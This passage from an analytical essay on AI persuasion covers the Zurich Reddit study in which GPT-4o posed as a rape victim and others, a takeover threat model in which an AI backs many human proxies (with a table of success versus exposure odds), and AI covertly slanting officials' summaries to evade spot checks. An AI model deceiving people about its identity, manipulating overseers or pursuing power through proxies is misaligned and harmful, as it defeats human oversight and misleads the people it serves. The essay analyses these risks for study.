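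But this assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first. Someone who has heard all the arguments may get bored, or may enjoy the company and ignore the politics. The chatbot would also have to persuade people to come back, and most voters didn't answer even one text.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to post on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without the users' knowledge or consent. People on the forum state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the AI's accounts changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters compared the same model's arguments with human ones written for that kind of discussion, and the model's arguments beat only about 78% of the human ones.

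The experiment was seriously unethical because the users never consented to it and the AI lied to them about who it was. Its invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. People who had been raped or abused may have confided in these accounts without knowing that an AI was writing the replies. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

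Linch thinks the dishonesty makes the result more relevant, because people who use AI to do harm will lie too. The false identities may also explain some of the AI's success. A reader may give a rape victim's opinion about sexual violence more weight than a stranger's, so the AI could have gained trust it hadn't earned. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare the same arguments with and without the invented identity, which they couldn't ethically do on an unsuspecting public.

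It is still some of the best evidence that AI can persuade people outside the laboratory, since nobody paid these users to read the comments. But we can learn little from it about reach, because people on this forum ask strangers to argue with them, and someone scrolling past a political post doesn't want an argument. A commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the forum's users also expect careful, well-researched arguments, which suit a language model.

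### People who don't argue back

Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but an AI wrote the replies in both cases. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their opinions more. This suggests that people don't necessarily trust an AI less when they know what it is.

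His explanation is that people see no point in trying to persuade a machine. In pilot studies, participants said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its developers have fixed its position in advance. When a friend says that evening exercise ruins your sleep, you may reply that you sleep well. You may not bother to argue with a chatbot that says the same thing, so you don't remind yourself of the reasons for your view.

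This weakens the sceptics' case, because it suggests that AI doesn't always need to hide what it is. Few people care much when other people exercise, though. But with conspiracy theories, which matter more to those who believe them, AI had about the same effect whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person. Staying quiet also doesn't imply trust, since a voter who lets a chatbot talk about immigration without interrupting may just be waiting for it to finish.

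### Judging skill by its effects

Linch takes the lack of visible effects as evidence about AI's skill as well as its reach. In his October 2026 essay for Forethought, a research organisation, he concludes that AI is overall somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, although it beat professionals in the laboratory.

He reconciles the two partly by defining persuasion broadly, to include winning arguments, attracting attention, building relationships, inventing ideologies and making some subjects unpleasant to think about. A chat about a policy tests only a small part of this. He also thinks the fundraising result overstates AI's lead, because the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound. He therefore gives more weight to his general impression of what AI has done in the world, though with moderate uncertainty.

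Impact can be a misleading measure of skill. If a salesman sells nothing because nobody opens the door, we can learn very little from his sales about how well he sells once inside. AI's small impact could likewise mean that few people have tried to use it for persuasion, that they used it clumsily, or that developers' safeguards stopped them. On Linch's broad definition, though, getting an audience is part of the skill, so a persuader who can't get one is less skilled.

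His measure is probably the better guide to how much influence AI has now, though the laboratory results may be more useful for estimating its influence if people started engaging with it.

### Patience and many proxies

*Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* takes the third view and finds it worrying. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each took control of a major country with ordinary human abilities. The essay argues that an AI with many people acting on its behalf could do the same, because it could put up with years of failure, as Lenin did until a war gave him his opportunity.

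Other people always constrain what a dictator can do, too. The essay argues that the AI wouldn't need unlimited power, only enough to have people build the infrastructure that would let it manage without them. Dictators have ordered projects on that scale, as Stalin did to get the atomic bomb.

The essay reports a friend's objection that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In a stock market, bargains are rare because many investors are looking for them. Power may be similar, since rivals are always looking for ways to gain it and people resist anyone who seems to be getting too much. The essay responds that this market breaks down in a crisis. Revolutions are common, and AI itself could cause a crisis, for instance by putting many people out of work.

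Another objection is that dictators were mostly lucky. The essay points out that they were much more openly ambitious than most people, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans years in advance. This is good evidence that ambition helps, but it doesn't show how often ambition succeeds, since plenty of people with similar plans ended up in prison or obscurity. The essay accepts that most such people fail, which is why it recommends backing many proxies.

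Backing more proxies also raises the chance that one will reveal the scheme. Suppose each proxy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking power and a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the AI, and that all these chances are independent.

| Number of proxies | Chance that at least one takes power | Chance that nobody exposes the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.004% |

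Secrecy is almost impossible with enough proxies to make success likely. An AI that worked in the open would avoid this problem, and politicians already use AI openly. But the proxies' chances aren't really independent, since only one person can rule a country at a time. A proxy who won power might also stop taking the AI's advice, unless the new government couldn't function without it.

Other people would have AI too. A commenter on the essay suggests that if everyone gets a skilled persuader, power may end up more evenly spread. Another replies that a few owners of very expensive machines could use them to gain power over everyone else. If all sides had equally skilled persuaders, whoever had the largest audience and the most trust would probably win, so reach would matter even more than it does now.

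### Influence through usefulness

An AI may not need to seek anyone's attention. Some people who discuss AI risk expect AI to gain influence mainly by being useful. A minister who gets good advice from an AI on many small questions will be inclined to trust it on a large one. If the AI also summarises the minister's documents and meetings, it affects which facts the minister sees, even if it never makes an argument.

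Critics reply that officials who rely on an AI's advice are deferring to a competent adviser, not being persuaded, and that democracies have survived many untrustworthy advisers. But a human adviser usually advises only a few leaders, who do much of their own thinking. One AI model could advise thousands of officials at once, and the same slant would affect them all. Critics also expect developers to control what their models say about the most important questions, such as whether AI is safe, but that would shift influence from the model to its developer.

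ChatGPT already has reach, because hundreds of millions of people start conversations with it themselves. Huxiu describes an experiment in which an AI quietly favoured one of two books, and 68% of people chose that one. If people would otherwise have split evenly between the books, the AI changed about 18 choices in every 100. Most such choices are trivial, but a service that people consult several times a day has many chances to influence what they choose.

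Trust built in this way is hard to check. Suppose an AI slants one summary a week and the minister compares 5% of all summaries with the original documents. On average, 20 weeks will pass before the minister checks a slanted one, and even then the slant might look like an honest mistake. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had resisted one of Claude's wrong answers still followed its advice more than half the time.

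The minister could ask a second AI to summarise the same documents and look for differences between the summaries. This would take little effort and reveal many slants, but it would miss any that both models share. Models trained on much of the same text may share quite a few.
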